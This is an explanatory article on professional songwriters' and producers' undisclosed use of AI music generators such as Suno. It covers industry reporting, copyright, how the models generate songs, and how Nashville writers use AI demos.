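# Hidden use of AI music generators by hit songwriters and producers

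## What Rolling Stone reported, and how a hit song is made

A music generator is software that produces finished audio, often with singing, from a written description, lyrics or an uploaded recording. The best known are Suno and Udio. In March 2026 the American magazine Rolling Stone reported that leading songwriters and producers use such programs heavily and keep quiet about it because they fear a public backlash.

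Nathan Brackett, who wrote the article, describes AI tools as "creeping into the workflows of top producers, songwriters, and artists", a line that The Week's *AI music* quoted in its digest of press comment. The article was out by 28 March, when Johnson (2026) repeated its most striking number in *Music Industry's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" AI Policy Hides Widespread Adoption*. According to a note on the article from the technology site The Verge, mirrored by The Verge Today (2026), musicians across genres use AI to try out arrangements, make demos (trial recordings for pitching a song) and create material for sampling.

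The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"* gives the fullest account of what Brackett found. Four music professionals speak in it under their own names about how far the practice has spread, but their evidence differs. Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, says she fed her own lyrics and chords into a generator and sent the demo to a star who was looking for songs, and the star wanted to record it. Michelle Lewis, who has written for Cher and Hilary Duff and co-founded the advocacy group Songwriters of North America, describes colleagues in Nashville and Los Angeles who turn lyrics and chords into fully arranged demos and privately like the results. Young Guru, for many years the rapper Jay-Z's sound engineer, estimates that "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop is now built on newly generated passages in the style of old soul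 records. The producer David Baron is convinced that AI-generated music has already reached the Billboard charts, the main American rankings of popular music.

The Decoder also reports, without naming a source, that the major labels have no software that reliably detects AI music, so the industry relies on an "honor system". Presumably this means that a label knows only what its writers and producers choose to tell it.

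Christy's story is the best evidence because it is a first-hand report from a writer with hits to her name, and it is enough to show that generators aren't only for amateurs. It is also the narrowest evidence, since it covers one song and one unnamed star. It ends with the star wanting to record the song and does not include a release. Lewis's account covers more people but is second-hand. She is hardly a promoter of the technology, since she also complains that AI is taking work in children's animation, where she has a second career.

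Young Guru's figure is harder to assess. The Decoder mentions no count of records behind it, and an engineer's impression depends on whose sessions the engineer attends. He has nothing to sell here. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) recounts that when the producer Timbaland announced an AI music project in June 2025, Young Guru publicly begged him to drop it and wrote that "human expression can never be reduced to this". But his figure could still be too high, because a critic alarmed by a trend may overestimate it about as easily as a salesman.

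On one reading, Baron's conviction was already common knowledge. Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, two acts whose makers say openly that they use AI, had charted on Billboard before the article appeared, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) notes, and Science Friday had covered the subject on 10 March in *AI music breaking onto charts*. Baron's claim is new only if he means records whose makers hid their use of a generator, and The Decoder's account names no such records. A public dispute over such a record came in the summer, when the producer Medasin published a breakdown alleging that "Rubberz", a viral hit by the rapper Fenix Flexin, was wholly AI-generated, as Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Responds To Viral Breakdown Claiming "Rubberz" Is "Fully" AI-Generated* (2026) reported.

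Of the four, only Christy describes her own use, which makes her account stronger evidence than a good deal of hearsay in either direction. Others have also had trouble getting firsthand accounts on the record. A reporter for the Nashville radio station WNXP kept hearing that songwriters were altering the voices on their demos with AI, but nobody would go on the record. According to Neon Music, the producer and YouTube commentator Rick Beato has also relayed what professionals told him in private. Ari's Take's *AI Music Is An Abomination* asks why, if every pop and R&B room uses generators, no songwriter or producer outside Suno's payroll talks about it with pride. The question has some force, but the silence doesn't show how many people use the tools, since many users might be too embarrassed to talk, as *AI Music Is An Abomination* itself acknowledges.

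### Where the Ozempic comparison came from

In a January 2026 interview with the British newspaper The Guardian, Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, repeated a comparison he had heard between his company and Ozempic, a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight but fewer admit to taking. VICE's *Will AI Be to Music What Ozempic Is to Weight Loss?* quotes him as saying, "It was described to me that we're the Ozempic of the music industry," and adding, "Everybody is on it, and nobody wants to talk about it." Neither VICE nor The Decoder identifies the person who first said it to him.

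Later coverage attributed the comparison differently. The Decoder's headline credited it to "insiders", although in the article itself Shulman repeats what others had told him. In The Week's digest of Brackett's article, Shulman makes the comparison himself. By October it was in the headline of an Irish Times column by the composer Jennifer Walshe, *AI music has become 'the Ozempic of the industry'* (Walshe, 2026), with "Everyone is on it" as the second half of the title. Shulman was talking about Suno, one company's product, but the headlines are about AI or AI music in general.

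The remark that "everybody is on it" is very weak evidence of how many professionals use generators. Shulman was repeating a compliment from an unnamed person, and his company gains if musicians believe that all their rivals have already signed up. He also cited private conversations elsewhere in the interview, saying that most people do not enjoy most of the time they spend making music and are "more comfortable admitting it" one-on-one. He may be right on both counts, and he is better placed than most to know who his customers are.

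### Suno and Udio

Suno is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Shulman, who has a physics degree from Harvard, started it with fellow employees of Kensho, a firm that makes AI tools for businesses. His work there on transcribing companies' earnings calls had drawn him to audio, according to Music Business Journal's *Generative AI in the Music Industry* (2025). Suno's main competitor, Udio, sells the same kind of service. In January 2026, WBUR described how Shulman and a research scientist, Christian Steinmetz, made a track with Suno. They typed in a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute), got back a rhythm with a flute line over it, and refined the track with editing tools, without playing any instruments themselves.

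By June 2026 Suno had raised $400 million and was valued at $5.4 billion, according to Saving Country Music's *AI Music Company Suno's New "Incubator" Program is Especially Evil* (2026). The company says more than 100 million people have used at least the free version, according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*. Paying subscribers can edit the generated tracks by hand, and since March 2026 they can generate songs in an AI version of their own voice.

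Suno generates 7 million tracks a day, according to Neon Music, and the summary of Walshe's column says it matches Spotify's entire catalogue every two weeks. The two figures agree if Spotify has about 100 million tracks, since 7 million a day comes to 98 million in two weeks. But these totals are weak evidence of whether hitmakers use Suno. Shulman wrote in November 2025 that many of Suno's users were making music "for the first time in their lives", and such people are not pitching songs to major artists. The totals would hardly change whether a few thousand professional writers all used Suno every day or all avoided it.

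### Who does what on a hit

The way people divide the work on a hit song helps explain where someone could use an AI music generator without outsiders noticing. A songwriter writes the melody, harmony and lyrics. A producer oversees the recording, chooses the sounds, often builds the whole instrumental track, and decides which performance to keep. Session musicians are players and singers who work by the job on other people's songs. A publisher signs songwriters, tries to place their songs with artists, and collects the money the songs earn. A record label signs artists, and pays for and markets their recordings.

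In practice, songwriting and producing overlap. According to Neon Music, labels put together teams of proven hitmakers to raise the odds that a single will succeed, and production choices now matter as much as the melody. Its example is "Manchild", whose credited writers are Amy Allen, the singer Sabrina Carpenter, and Jack Antonoff, who is also a producer. On a song like that, it can be hard to separate the writing from the producing, and so to tell which of them AI helped with, if it was used.

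Many singers record songs that other people wrote. To pitch a song, the writer makes a demo, a trial recording not meant for release. A voice memo with a guitar is seldom enough, because a busy star or label executive wants to hear roughly what the finished record would sound like. Nashville writers used to pay a "track guy" $500 to $1,000 for a professional demo, according to a December 2025 report by The Verge that Digitpatrox reposted. Earlier still, publishers gave out contracts freely and paid for a band and demos, according to *Suno Demos* (Lefsetz, 2026), which draws on a conversation with Kenny Greenberg, a guitarist who has been in Nashville since the seventies. That money is gone, and many writers now make their demos with Suno.

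Songwriters and producers can easily use an AI generator secretly on a demo, because only a handful of people in the business hear the recording before it is filed away.

### The two copyrights in every record

A record involves two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody, harmony and lyrics, and is held by the songwriters, commonly together with their publishers. The other covers the sound recording, which is one particular performance of the song, and usually belongs to the label or the artist.

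Suppose a writer composes a song on a guitar, pays a player to record a demo, and places the song with a star, who makes a new recording. The demo and the star's version are two sound recordings of one composition. The public hears only the star's version, so the demo's owner has almost no market for it, and the songwriter's income comes from the composition.

A producer who samples two bars from a 1971 soul record and loops them under a new song uses both the old recording and the old composition, and needs permission, known as clearance, from the owners of both. Clearance can be complicated and expensive, the owners can refuse, and the maker of the new song has to give the sampled artist part of the publishing (the income from the composition), as The Ringer (2023) explains. A producer who uses AI to generate two bars in the style of 1971 has no obvious owner to ask. This partly explains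 why Young Guru's claim about hip-hop is believable, whether or not his number is right.

### Three uses of AI that people confuse

In public debates about "AI music", people often conflate three things: songs made entirely by a generator, human records that include some generated audio, and human recordings of songs that began as AI demos.

The songs of Xania Monet, an invented singer, are wholly AI in the sense that AI generates the music and singing, which need not include the lyrics. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the words and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs and performances. Billboard reported that the project won a multimillion-dollar record deal, according to Michigan Public. Wholly AI songs are not always secret. Jones is open about her method, whereas the Velvet Sundown, a supposed indie band, had collected millions of streams on Spotify in the summer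 of 2025 before fans learned that a generator had made all of its music. The French streaming service Deezer found that 44% of the songs uploaded to it each day were AI-generated, according to The Week. That figure counts uploads, most of which may have hardly any listeners, and does not measure AI use by hit songwriters. According to The Week's summary of Brackett's article, most musicians are not generating entire songs from scratch.

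A record can also be mostly human work but include generated audio that the public hears, such as a backing vocal, a string line or an imitation soul sample. Young Guru's estimate is about this kind of use. A producer named Fawaz answered his critics with a video of his working method, in which Suno turned his singing, which he called terrible, into a polished commercial vocal. The Music Network, reporting on the video, distinguishes this from the machine learning that studios now routinely use to repair old audio, mix and master, or separate a recording into its layers. The distinction matters when reading broader claims. WNXP quotes Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, as saying "I've seen AI in every studio, in every session". If he was counting noise removal, that could be literally true even if none of those sessions used a generator.

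A song can also begin as an AI demo and end as a human recording. A writer has Suno produce the demo, an artist likes it, and the artist's band and producer record the song from scratch. The released recording may contain no generated audio, but it can still keep ideas from the demo, such as a drum pattern the band copied, a way of phrasing the chorus, or perhaps a chord the writer would not have thought of. Christy and Lewis are both talking about demos, so two of the four witnesses in The Decoder's account, including the only one with a first-hand story, are describing a practice that need not leave any generated sound on the record. In Saving Country Music's *No, AI Is Not "Just Like AutoTune"*, the country singer Joe Nichols also describes Nashville writers using Suno demos to pitch songs to artists. Baron's remark could refer to any of the three practices.

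It is not clear what to call such a song. In July 2026 the record industry proposed the label "AI-generated" for music made mainly by AI and "AI-assisted" for human work with some generative AI in it. Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools* asks whether "AI-assisted" should apply when people wrote the song and a Suno demo only helped them flesh out the writing or influenced the production. Applying the label in such cases would cover records on which humans made every sound, but not applying it would let a writer like Christy use a generator on every song she pitches without ever having to disclose it.

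## How an AI music generator makes a song

The general method for turning lyrics and chords like Lauren Christy's into a demo is public, but Suno's own version is public only in outline. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) notes that Suno and Udio introduced full-song generation without technical reports. Since 2025, however, several research groups have released open models that also produce whole songs with singing, and their papers describe in detail how the models work. Shulman has also discussed some of Suno's design choices in an interview.

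### Compressing sound into tokens

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples (different from hip-hop samples), each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 48,000 samples a second, the rate Shulman mentions for Suno, a three-minute stereo song has 180 × 48,000 × 2 = 17,280,000 samples. Some early neural networks generated audio one sample at a time, but millions of steps take far too long, and a single sample carries almost no musical information.

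Most current generators therefore work on a compressed version of the audio. A neural codec is a pair of networks trained on real recordings: an encoder turns the sound into a much shorter description, and a decoder turns the description back into sound. *HeartMuLa* (2026) presents an open family of music models whose encoder produces 12.5 frames a second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. The encoder describes each frame with eight whole numbers, or tokens, each identifying one of 8,192 entries in its own table. It picks the entry in the first table closest to the frame, subtracts it, picks the entry in the second table closest to the remainder, and continues through all eight tables. The first token is a rough approximation of the frame, and the rest are increasingly fine corrections.

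At that rate, the three-minute song shrinks from 17,280,000 samples to 180 × 12.5 × 8 = 18,000 tokens, or one token for every 960 samples. The file shrinks by a similar factor. Each token is one of 8,192 entries and takes 13 bits to store, so all the tokens fit into about 29 kilobytes. At 16 bits a sample, as on a CD, the same song takes about 35 megabytes.

Other models use very different rates. MusicGen, an instrumental model from 2023, uses 200 tokens a second, so three minutes of music would take 36,000. The tokenizer in *YuE2* (2026) produces only 25 a second, or 4,500 for the same length. But these tokens mainly record the words, pitch and timing, so a second model has to supply the rest of the sound.

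Compression makes sung words harder to recognize. The HeartMuLa team ran recordings through several codecs and had lyric-recognition software transcribe the words. The software got 14% of the words wrong on the originals and 26% wrong after HeartMuLa's codec, which had the best result of the codecs compared. The test involved no music generation, so some of the slurred singing in AI songs could well come from compression alone, though the software may miss words that a person would catch.

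### Predicting the next token, or removing noise

An autoregressive model builds a song from beginning to end. A network takes the user's instructions and all the tokens so far, and gives a probability for every possible next token. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Chatbots produce text the same way. In symbols, the probability of a song with tokens u₁ to u_N under instructions c is the product, over all N tokens, of p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, c). Because each draw is random, the same prompt gives a different song every time.

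HeartMuLa splits this work between two networks. A large one predicts the first, rough token of each frame, and one about a tenth of its size predicts the other seven. For a three-minute song, the large network predicts 2,250 tokens instead of 18,000.

A diffusion model works on the whole song at once, usually in a compressed form made of continuous values instead of tokens. In training, researchers mix real music with random noise, and the network learns to tell the two apart. To make a new song, the program starts with pure noise, and the network removes the noise over a series of steps. Many recent song models use a variant called flow matching, in which the mixture at time t is (1 − t) × noise + t × music. As t increases, this mixture moves in the direction music − noise. The network learns to predict that direction, and the program follows it in small steps from pure noise at t = 0 to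 music at t = 1.

An autoregressive model takes more steps to make a longer song, while a diffusion model takes the same number of steps but does more computing in each. This can make diffusion very fast. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its open model, which uses diffusion for the audio, makes a full song in under two seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip. Autoregression has an advantage with lyrics because the words are part of the same sequence as the music, whereas a diffusion model has to get or work out the timing of the words separately. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite one comparison that used the same data and architecture for both methods and found neither better overall.

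Several of the newest systems combine a language model with a diffusion model. In ACE-Step 1.5, the language model turns the user's request into a plan for the song, including lyrics and a description, and the diffusion model produces audio from the plan. The weak point of such designs is that the diffusion model trains on clean plans taken from real songs but makes new songs from the language model's plans. Mistakes in those plans can make the audio worse.

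In the last step, a decoder turns the tokens or the cleaned-up values back into a sound wave. Decoding can leave regular traces in the audio that detectors look for.

### How the lyrics and the style get in

HeartMuLa accepts style tags, a short reference audio clip, and lyrics with markers such as "verse" and "chorus". It converts each input into numbers separately and puts the results in front of the token sequence, so that they influence every prediction. According to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), ACE-Step 1.5 uses separate encoders for the description, the lyrics and the timbre (tone colour) of a reference recording.

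Control over the details is weaker than this suggests, and HeartMuLa's training recipe offers one possible reason. The team gave genre tags a 95% chance of appearing in training, timbre tags 50% and instrument tags only 25%, so the model saw far more examples of following a genre than of following a request for a particular instrument. If commercial models have a similar imbalance, that would help explain why a generator can get the country genre right but leave out the pedal steel a user asked for.

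A program can also strengthen the instructions. At each step it makes one prediction with them and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without + w × (with − without), where w is greater than 1.

A higher w keeps the result closer to the prompt but reduces variety and can make the sound worse. The HeartMuLa paper reports that, in the part of its codec that turns tokens back into audio, w = 1.5 did better than 1.25 on most automatic measures, but 1.25 sounded smoother and less harsh to listeners.

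Many developers add a final round of training on preferences. They give the model pairs of outputs, one better than the other, so that it learns to produce more like the better one. HeartMuLa's pairs came from automatic scores for things like pronunciation and audio quality. Preference training can improve the vocals a good deal, but Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that it can also make a model's output less diverse.

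### What Suno has said about its own design

Shulman gives his fullest account in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, which predates Suno's current models. When a user requests a 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, Suno uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write the lyrics. Suno also expands the style words into more detailed cues. Its music models then turn the lyrics and cues into sound by modeling the sound wave itself. Shulman says the company deliberately gave these models no notes or list of instruments, because a model limited to the twelve tones of Western music could never produce anything else.

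"Raw sound" here seems to mean sound without musical notation. It can't mean that Suno predicts all 48,000 samples in every second, because Shulman also says the company became possible when it found a way to "compress audio really, really efficiently", so Suno presumably has something like a neural codec.

Shulman says Suno chose autoregression over diffusion because it wanted complete songs of about three minutes, even if they sounded worse than the short clips other companies were making. For a long time, he says, every competitor had crisper audio, and people could recognise a Suno song within a second by its poor sound. The choice looks less clear-cut now that DiffRhythm, an open flow-matching model from 2025, can generate songs of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds without autoregression.

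He adds that Suno's models are "pretty small", which makes them quick, and that much of their improvement comes from data on which songs users prefer. He doesn't give a token rate or explain how the compressed form becomes sound again. The training material is disputed, although Suno has acknowledged in court that it involved tens of millions of recordings.

Shulman says that with a prompt as short as the road-trip one, the language model will "probably get it wrong" when it writes the lyrics, because it has so little information. Stock lines about highways and sunsets are a safe guess when the only detail is "road trip," so the lyrics can easily end up clichéd. Professional songwriters can avoid this by pasting in their own words, as Christy did.

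Shulman says Suno is very good at country and pop, and suggests that it may do better in genres that are "somewhat more formulaic". That makes it more useful to a Nashville writer who needs a conventional demo quickly than to a producer looking for a new sound. Shulman says users who keep trying will still find remarkable results in the genres where Suno fails more often.

### The versions professionals were using

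Suno's current models date from 9 September 2026. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) presents three: v6, the main model for paying subscribers; v6-wild, a less predictable model for subscribers; and v6-mini, a faster model that anyone can use. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno is retiring all its earlier models as v6 rolls out, as it agreed to do in its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music.

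The professionals in Brackett's article were describing older software. Version 5.5 came out on 26 March 2026, after the work they described. Contrary Research dates v5 to September 2025 and v4.5 to May 2025, so their demos presumably came from one of these, an earlier version, or another company's generator. Many of today's editing functions did not exist yet. The tool that won over Christy's star was more primitive, so the case for using a generator is probably stronger now.

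Udio stopped letting users download their own tracks after it settled with Universal Music, according to WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*. This makes Udio of little use to someone who wants to send a demo to a label.

### Turning a voice memo into a full arrangement

Suno's most useful function for a songwriter may be turning a rough recording into a full production. The user uploads a voice memo, such as a chorus with guitar, describes a style and can add lyrics. Suno returns a new recording with a full arrangement and a polished singer. The Audio Influence slider controls how closely the result follows the upload. Jack Righteous' guide *How to Change Voices in Suno (and Use Your Own)* suggests about 80% for keeping the melody while changing the singer.

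The result doesn't have to contain any of the original performance. Jack Righteous explains that the upload can guide the melody, rhythm and delivery, but Suno generates a new performance, so anyone who needs their exact vocal should record and mix it in the usual way.

Suno hasn't explained how its system transfers the melody. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes one method, used in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The program extracts melody tokens from a reference song and gives them to the model with the new lyrics and style tags, and the model generates a new version that follows the melody. The tokens hold only a coarse outline of the vocal line, so an unusual passing note or a delayed entry could easily get lost. If Suno works in a similar way, a writer would need to check that the demo still has the tune they wrote.

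Since August 2026, writers have had a more exact way to do this. *Introducing Studio 2.0* (Phipps, 2026) describes an update that lets Suno Studio, the company's browser-based editing program, accept MIDI, a format that records which notes someone played and when, but not the sound. A writer can play the chords on a keyboard and use them as a prompt for new audio. Phipps, who manages the product, writes that a text prompt is "no substitute for playing in a part with a MIDI keyboard". Although he was promoting the new feature, this is a notable concession from a company whose best-known product turns text into songs.

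Subscribers can also adapt the model to their own catalogue by uploading at least six tracks, from which Suno trains a personal version (Suno, *Introducing v5.5*, 2026). Shulman says in *Suno v5.5* (2026) that the music this version makes "sounds more like you". Six tracks is very little material, and it is unclear how much of a writer's style the model captures. It could capture the production of the uploaded tracks better than the songwriting.

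### Keeping a singer, and singing in the user's own voice

A generator can produce a different singing voice for every song, which is inconvenient for anyone making several demos for one project. Suno introduced Personas to let users apply the singing voice and style of a finished Suno song to new ones. According to Suno's *Voices FAQ*, Personas are now in the menu for Voices, the function introduced with v5.5 that generates singing in the user's own voice.

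Suno's official guide, *Voices*, explains how users can generate songs in an imitation of their own voice. The user records or uploads between 15 seconds and four minutes of audio and selects the best part, up to two minutes long. If there is music in the background, Suno isolates the vocal first. The user then reads a short phrase aloud so Suno can check that the speaker and the singer are the same person. Finally, the user enters lyrics and a style, and Suno generates two songs.

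The check is meant to prevent people from copying someone else's voice, including a public figure's. A writer therefore can't officially use Voices to play a star a song in the star's own voice. Some open developers are even stricter. The HeartMuLa team processes reference audio in a way that leaves out the singer's timbre, because they didn't want to release a model that could copy a voice.

The generated voice may not sound like the user, in which case Suno advises turning up Audio Influence and recording without accompaniment. Phipps (2026), in *Your Voice, Reimagined*, adds that a humming fridge or an echoing bathroom can spoil the result. Writers who publish a song and allow remixing also risk having their voice turn up in other users' versions of it.

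### Splitting a track into stems

Producers usually want just one part of a song, such as the drums or the vocal, so that they can replace the rest. Stem separation takes a mixed recording and returns its layers as separate files. Developers usually train a network on songds for which they have both the mix and the original layers, until it can estimate the layers of a mix it wasn't trained on. Separation works least well where sounds overlap. For example, a cymbal and the "s" in a sung word share many frequencies, so some of one can end up in the file for the other.

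Separation is probably necessary even for Suno's own songs. Shulman says the models "don't know that there's vocals and instruments", which suggests that they generate each song as a single mixture. Some open models avoid this problem. YuE, released in 2025, predicts the vocals and the accompaniment as separate streams of tokens, so at least those two layers don't need to be separated afterward.

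Studio can separate both Suno songs and outside recordings into stems, which it exports as 32-bit files at 48,000 samples a second. This format can't restore detail that the generator never produced or that the separation blurred. A producer may get a cleaner part by having Studio generate one instrument to fit the existing music, which also avoids hiring a player.

### Changing one section

Early users who disliked one line often had to regenerate the whole song and hope the good parts came back. With v6, according to Shulman, they can add a gospel choir to the chorus by asking in plain language, or change a single word, without altering the rest of the song. They can also point to a riff at a particular moment and have Suno isolate the guitar and build a beat around it.

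Open models show how an edit like this can work. The program blanks out one stretch of the compressed song and has the model fill it in, using the music on both sides as context. ACE-Step 1.5 calls this repainting. The joins are the hard part because the new passage has to match the old one in tempo, tone and the singer's voice.

Timing has been a problem for Suno too. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), a release note from 8 October, announces better detection of the first beat in new clips and says users will need to line clips up by hand less often, particularly with unaccompanied vocals. Producers using Studio before then evidently spent some of their time doing this.

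TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation*, an independent test of the first version, calls it "Great for a tune-up" but wouldn't choose it as a composer. Studio has gained many functions since, so the verdict on its editing may be out of date. Its weakness as a composer would matter less to hit songwriters, because they already have a song when they open the program.

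Studio 2.0 still couldn't run standard plugins, the add-on effects and instruments that most producers have collected over years, according to RouteNote's *Suno Studio 2.0 Launches With MIDI Support*. A producer who wants to use them has to export the stems and finish the record in other software, where a generated guitar part is an ordinary audio file listed alongside the parts that people played.

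## AI demos and the people who used to be paid for them

Generators appeal to songwriters mainly because they take over the stage between writing a song and pitching it, which used to cost money and take days. Charlie Harding reported on this change in Nashville for The Verge in December 2025, and Digitpatrox's *The future of country music is here, and it's AI* reproduces his article. One of his examples is "Hold On To You", which Patrick Irwin wrote with Sam Fink and Duane Deerweater.

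### From voice memo to pitch

Normally, the three writers would have finished the words and melody, recorded a voice memo with a guitar, and taken it to a "track guy", a producer who builds demos, usually for $500 to $1,000. The track guy would have added drums, bass, guitars and harmonies. A demo with a full set of players costs more. A part-time Nashville songwriter writes in RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026) that a really polished one takes thousands of dollars and a couple of days with a producer, session musicians and engineers.

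Instead, one of the three opened Suno, uploaded the voice memo and typed in a request for traditional country with a male voice and a nineties feel. Thirty seconds later they had two complete demos.

Either way, the writers then give the demo to a publisher, the publisher passes it to labels and managers, and some of them play it for the artist. If the artist records the song, people in Nashville call it a cut. Jon Sherwood, who wrote for Bailey Zimmerman and Luke Combs, told Harding that the fastest he has seen a song go from the writing session to country radio is two years.

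The two days saved by using an AI demo hardly matter for a song that takes two years, but they do matter when a star is choosing songs this week. When a "big star" texted Lauren Christy to ask for material, she sent back a finished demo almost immediately, according to The Decoder. Maggie Reaves, a Nashville writer with a publishing deal, had one day to write a song for a major artist. She ran what she wrote through Suno, and her publisher told her it was going straight to the singer. She might not have found a track guy available that quickly at any price.

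One attempt takes thirty seconds, but a writer may need many. The RealClearBooks songwriter uploaded a rough recording of a pop-country tune and asked for a faithful cover. One version sounded like a hit single until a wildly unsuitable drum came in during the second verse. Others had discordant moments or sounded dull. After many tries, the songwriter kept two, downloaded them as separate instrumental tracks, and assembled the best parts at home. Working this way takes closer to an evening than thirty seconds, and it requires some skill at mixing.

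The sound is also worse than a studio's, though often good enough for a demo. Harding compares it to an over-compressed MP3, with a grainy, over-tuned voice. Reaves says about 70% of what she gets is good enough to play in a car, where traffic noise hides the flaws, and to give an artist a clear picture of the finished song.

Reaves writes about 200 songs a year and used to save up $500 for each demo. Demoing all of them would have cost $100,000, which she was never going to spend. Her subscription costs $96 a year, or 48 cents a song. Suppose, for illustration, that she used to pay for ten demos a year. The subscription then saves her $4,904 and gives her 190 demos that would not otherwise have existed. The people who made her demos lose $5,000, which is serious if many of their clients do the same, but is a twentieth of the $100,000 that the price comparison suggests. Some publishers are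 also running their old catalogues through Suno to find new angles on forgotten songs, and they would probably not have hired a band to do that.

### What artists do with the demos

The country singer Joe Nichols's story, unlike Christy's, includes a named record that came out. Brett Warren, Jason Sellers and Lance Miller wrote "Say La V" without AI, as a joke according to Nichols, and used Suno to make the demo. Nichols first replied that it was too pop, but he kept humming the melody and changed his mind. He recorded a more country version and released it on 17 July 2026. Saving Country Music, which relayed the interview, described that version as still pretty pop.

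Nichols says he was won over by the melody, which human songwriters wrote. Suno's arrangement nearly lost the songwriters the cut. A plain guitar demo might have worked better on him, but the tune may also have stuck because the demo was so catchy.

In another case, the artist wanted the generated sound itself. Country star Kenny Chesney brought a demo to the studio and asked for the sound of one instrument on it to be copied exactly. His guitarist, Kenny Greenberg, told him that the demo was made with Suno and that the instrument did not exist. The sound was a blend of guitar and keyboard. Greenberg said he would get as close as he could, according to Lefsetz.

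Chesney evidently didn't know what he was listening to. Nichols says that singers who deny using AI are "lying through their teeth", but adds that some may not know they are using it. The second claim is more plausible, because an artist can honestly say he never uses Suno himself while choosing his songs from Suno demos and asking his band to imitate them.

Nichols does put songs he has written into a generator, to find out whether they come back as, say, bluesy gospel or bluegrass, and he uses the result to check his own judgement. He says he goes no further. He avoids the generated voices because no human singer can match them, a complaint Christy has also heard. In The Decoder, she recalls a singer who listened to an AI demo and said, "I hate this robot. She's singing it better than I am."

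The soul and pop singer Teddy Swims restyles songs in much the same way, but to explore arrangements. He and his producers finish a melody and lyrics with an acoustic guitar, upload the recording, and ask to hear it as a country song or a rock song. MusicRadar's *What we'll do is maybe just take an acoustic* reports that he said in a talk at South by Southwest Sydney that trying so many styles by hand could take months. The admission drew heavy criticism. He also said his producer had used AI to change one word of a vocal so that Swims did not have to go back to the studio and sing the line fifteen times. If that vocal was meant for release, listeners would hear a generated word on an otherwise human record.

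Other musicians describe similar habits. Ali Gatie, a singer-songwriter, was unimpressed when he first tried Suno but now uses it to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Michael McFarland of the Cleveland band Messmaker told WYSU (2026) that he sometimes tests a song in different genres, and that AI tools are already common in the Nashville writing circles he works with. Jacob Durrett, a producer at the Nashville company Big Loud, calls Suno "a productivity boost more than a creative boost". He could play a song in any style himself, but it would take him longer.

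Nashville producer A.B. Eastwood objects to this kind of shortcut. He and some collaborators were halfway through writing a song when his co-producer suggested running it through Suno to hear it as 1990s R&B. He says in Nashville Scene that it "felt like cheating", because the group hadn't yet thought hard about the song themselves. He believes that getting stuck often leads a song somewhere unexpected.

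Swims and Eastwood may disagree less than they seem to. Swims uploads songs he has already written, while Eastwood was shocked that his group hadn't finished theirs. But Suno can also change a finished song. The RealClearBooks songwriter asked only for a cover and received a new minor chord in the bridge, a last chorus an octave higher and altered backing vocals, and thought all of them improvements. A different chord is arguably part of the composition, so someone who keeps it has unintentionally used Suno to help write the song as well as perform it.

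A writer can also release the AI-generated recording instead of stopping at the demo. Jack Tempchin, who wrote "Peaceful Easy Feeling", sang his songs into Suno, often with no instrument, and released the results as an album, *The Magic Mirror*. He told Lefsetz that he does not use Suno to write. The compositions are therefore his, but the performances are generated, so the album belongs with AI recordings rather than human recordings of AI demos. Tempchin's procedure was the same as Reaves's until he decided to release the files.

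### Demos in the star's own voice

Some demos imitate the singer they are meant for. Voice-transfer software changes the tone colour of a recorded singing voice to another person's while keeping the notes and timing. Digitpatrox reports Harding's finding that writers are pitching songs to Jelly Roll and Dustin Lynch with imitations of the two men's voices. Lynch's manager, Brad Belanger, confirmed it and added, "What a world we're moving into." Jelly Roll's representatives would not comment publicly.

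Belanger's confirmation is unusually good evidence because he works for someone who receives these demos and has no product to promote. It also fits the rumours WNXP heard about altered demo voices. In American Songwriter's *From Studio to Stage*, Jenna Andrews, who has written for BTS and Sabrina Carpenter, describes the practice more warmly, as a way for artists to hear how a song might sound in their own voice. She doubts that AI will ever replace human production.

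Suno's identity check should prevent this, so these writers presumably use other software for that step. Imitating the star's voice can help sell a song because a busy star has to imagine singing it. A demo singer with a similar voice makes that easier, and an imitation of the star makes it easier still. The songwriter can also sing the underlying vocal instead of hiring someone.

### Suno's songwriting camps

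Suno is also approaching professional writers directly. Labels and publishers have long run songwriting camps, where writers work in small groups, usually for several days, to produce a batch of songs. Suno held one in Los Angeles at the end of January 2026, during Grammy week, the city's busiest week for the music business. Kristin Robinson of Billboard visited the camp and interviewed Mikey Shulman the next day. In the interview, she said the company had been inviting people in to see the process. According to Billboard's introduction, Suno has held several camps and has a private VIP programme.

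The camps add little evidence that use is widespread, because a company that wants hitmakers as customers would run them whether or not hitmakers already used its product. But Suno is clearly courting professionals as well as amateurs, which makes it harder to see professional use as accidental. Shulman told Robinson that his users range from Grammy winners to grandmothers.

### What a writer keeps by working alone

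Michelle Lewis says songwriters tell her privately that AI music generators are "kind of awesome". The reasons she gives in The Decoder are mostly about ownership: "You don't have to split your copyright; you can write by yourself". Writers also save money on demos and don't have to pay a producer.

A track guy who makes a demo of a finished song normally takes a flat fee and owns none of the composition, so using AI instead saves only the fee. A producer who builds the track while the song is still being written is often a co-writer, so using AI instead can save the other writers a share of everything the composition earns for as long as the copyright lasts.

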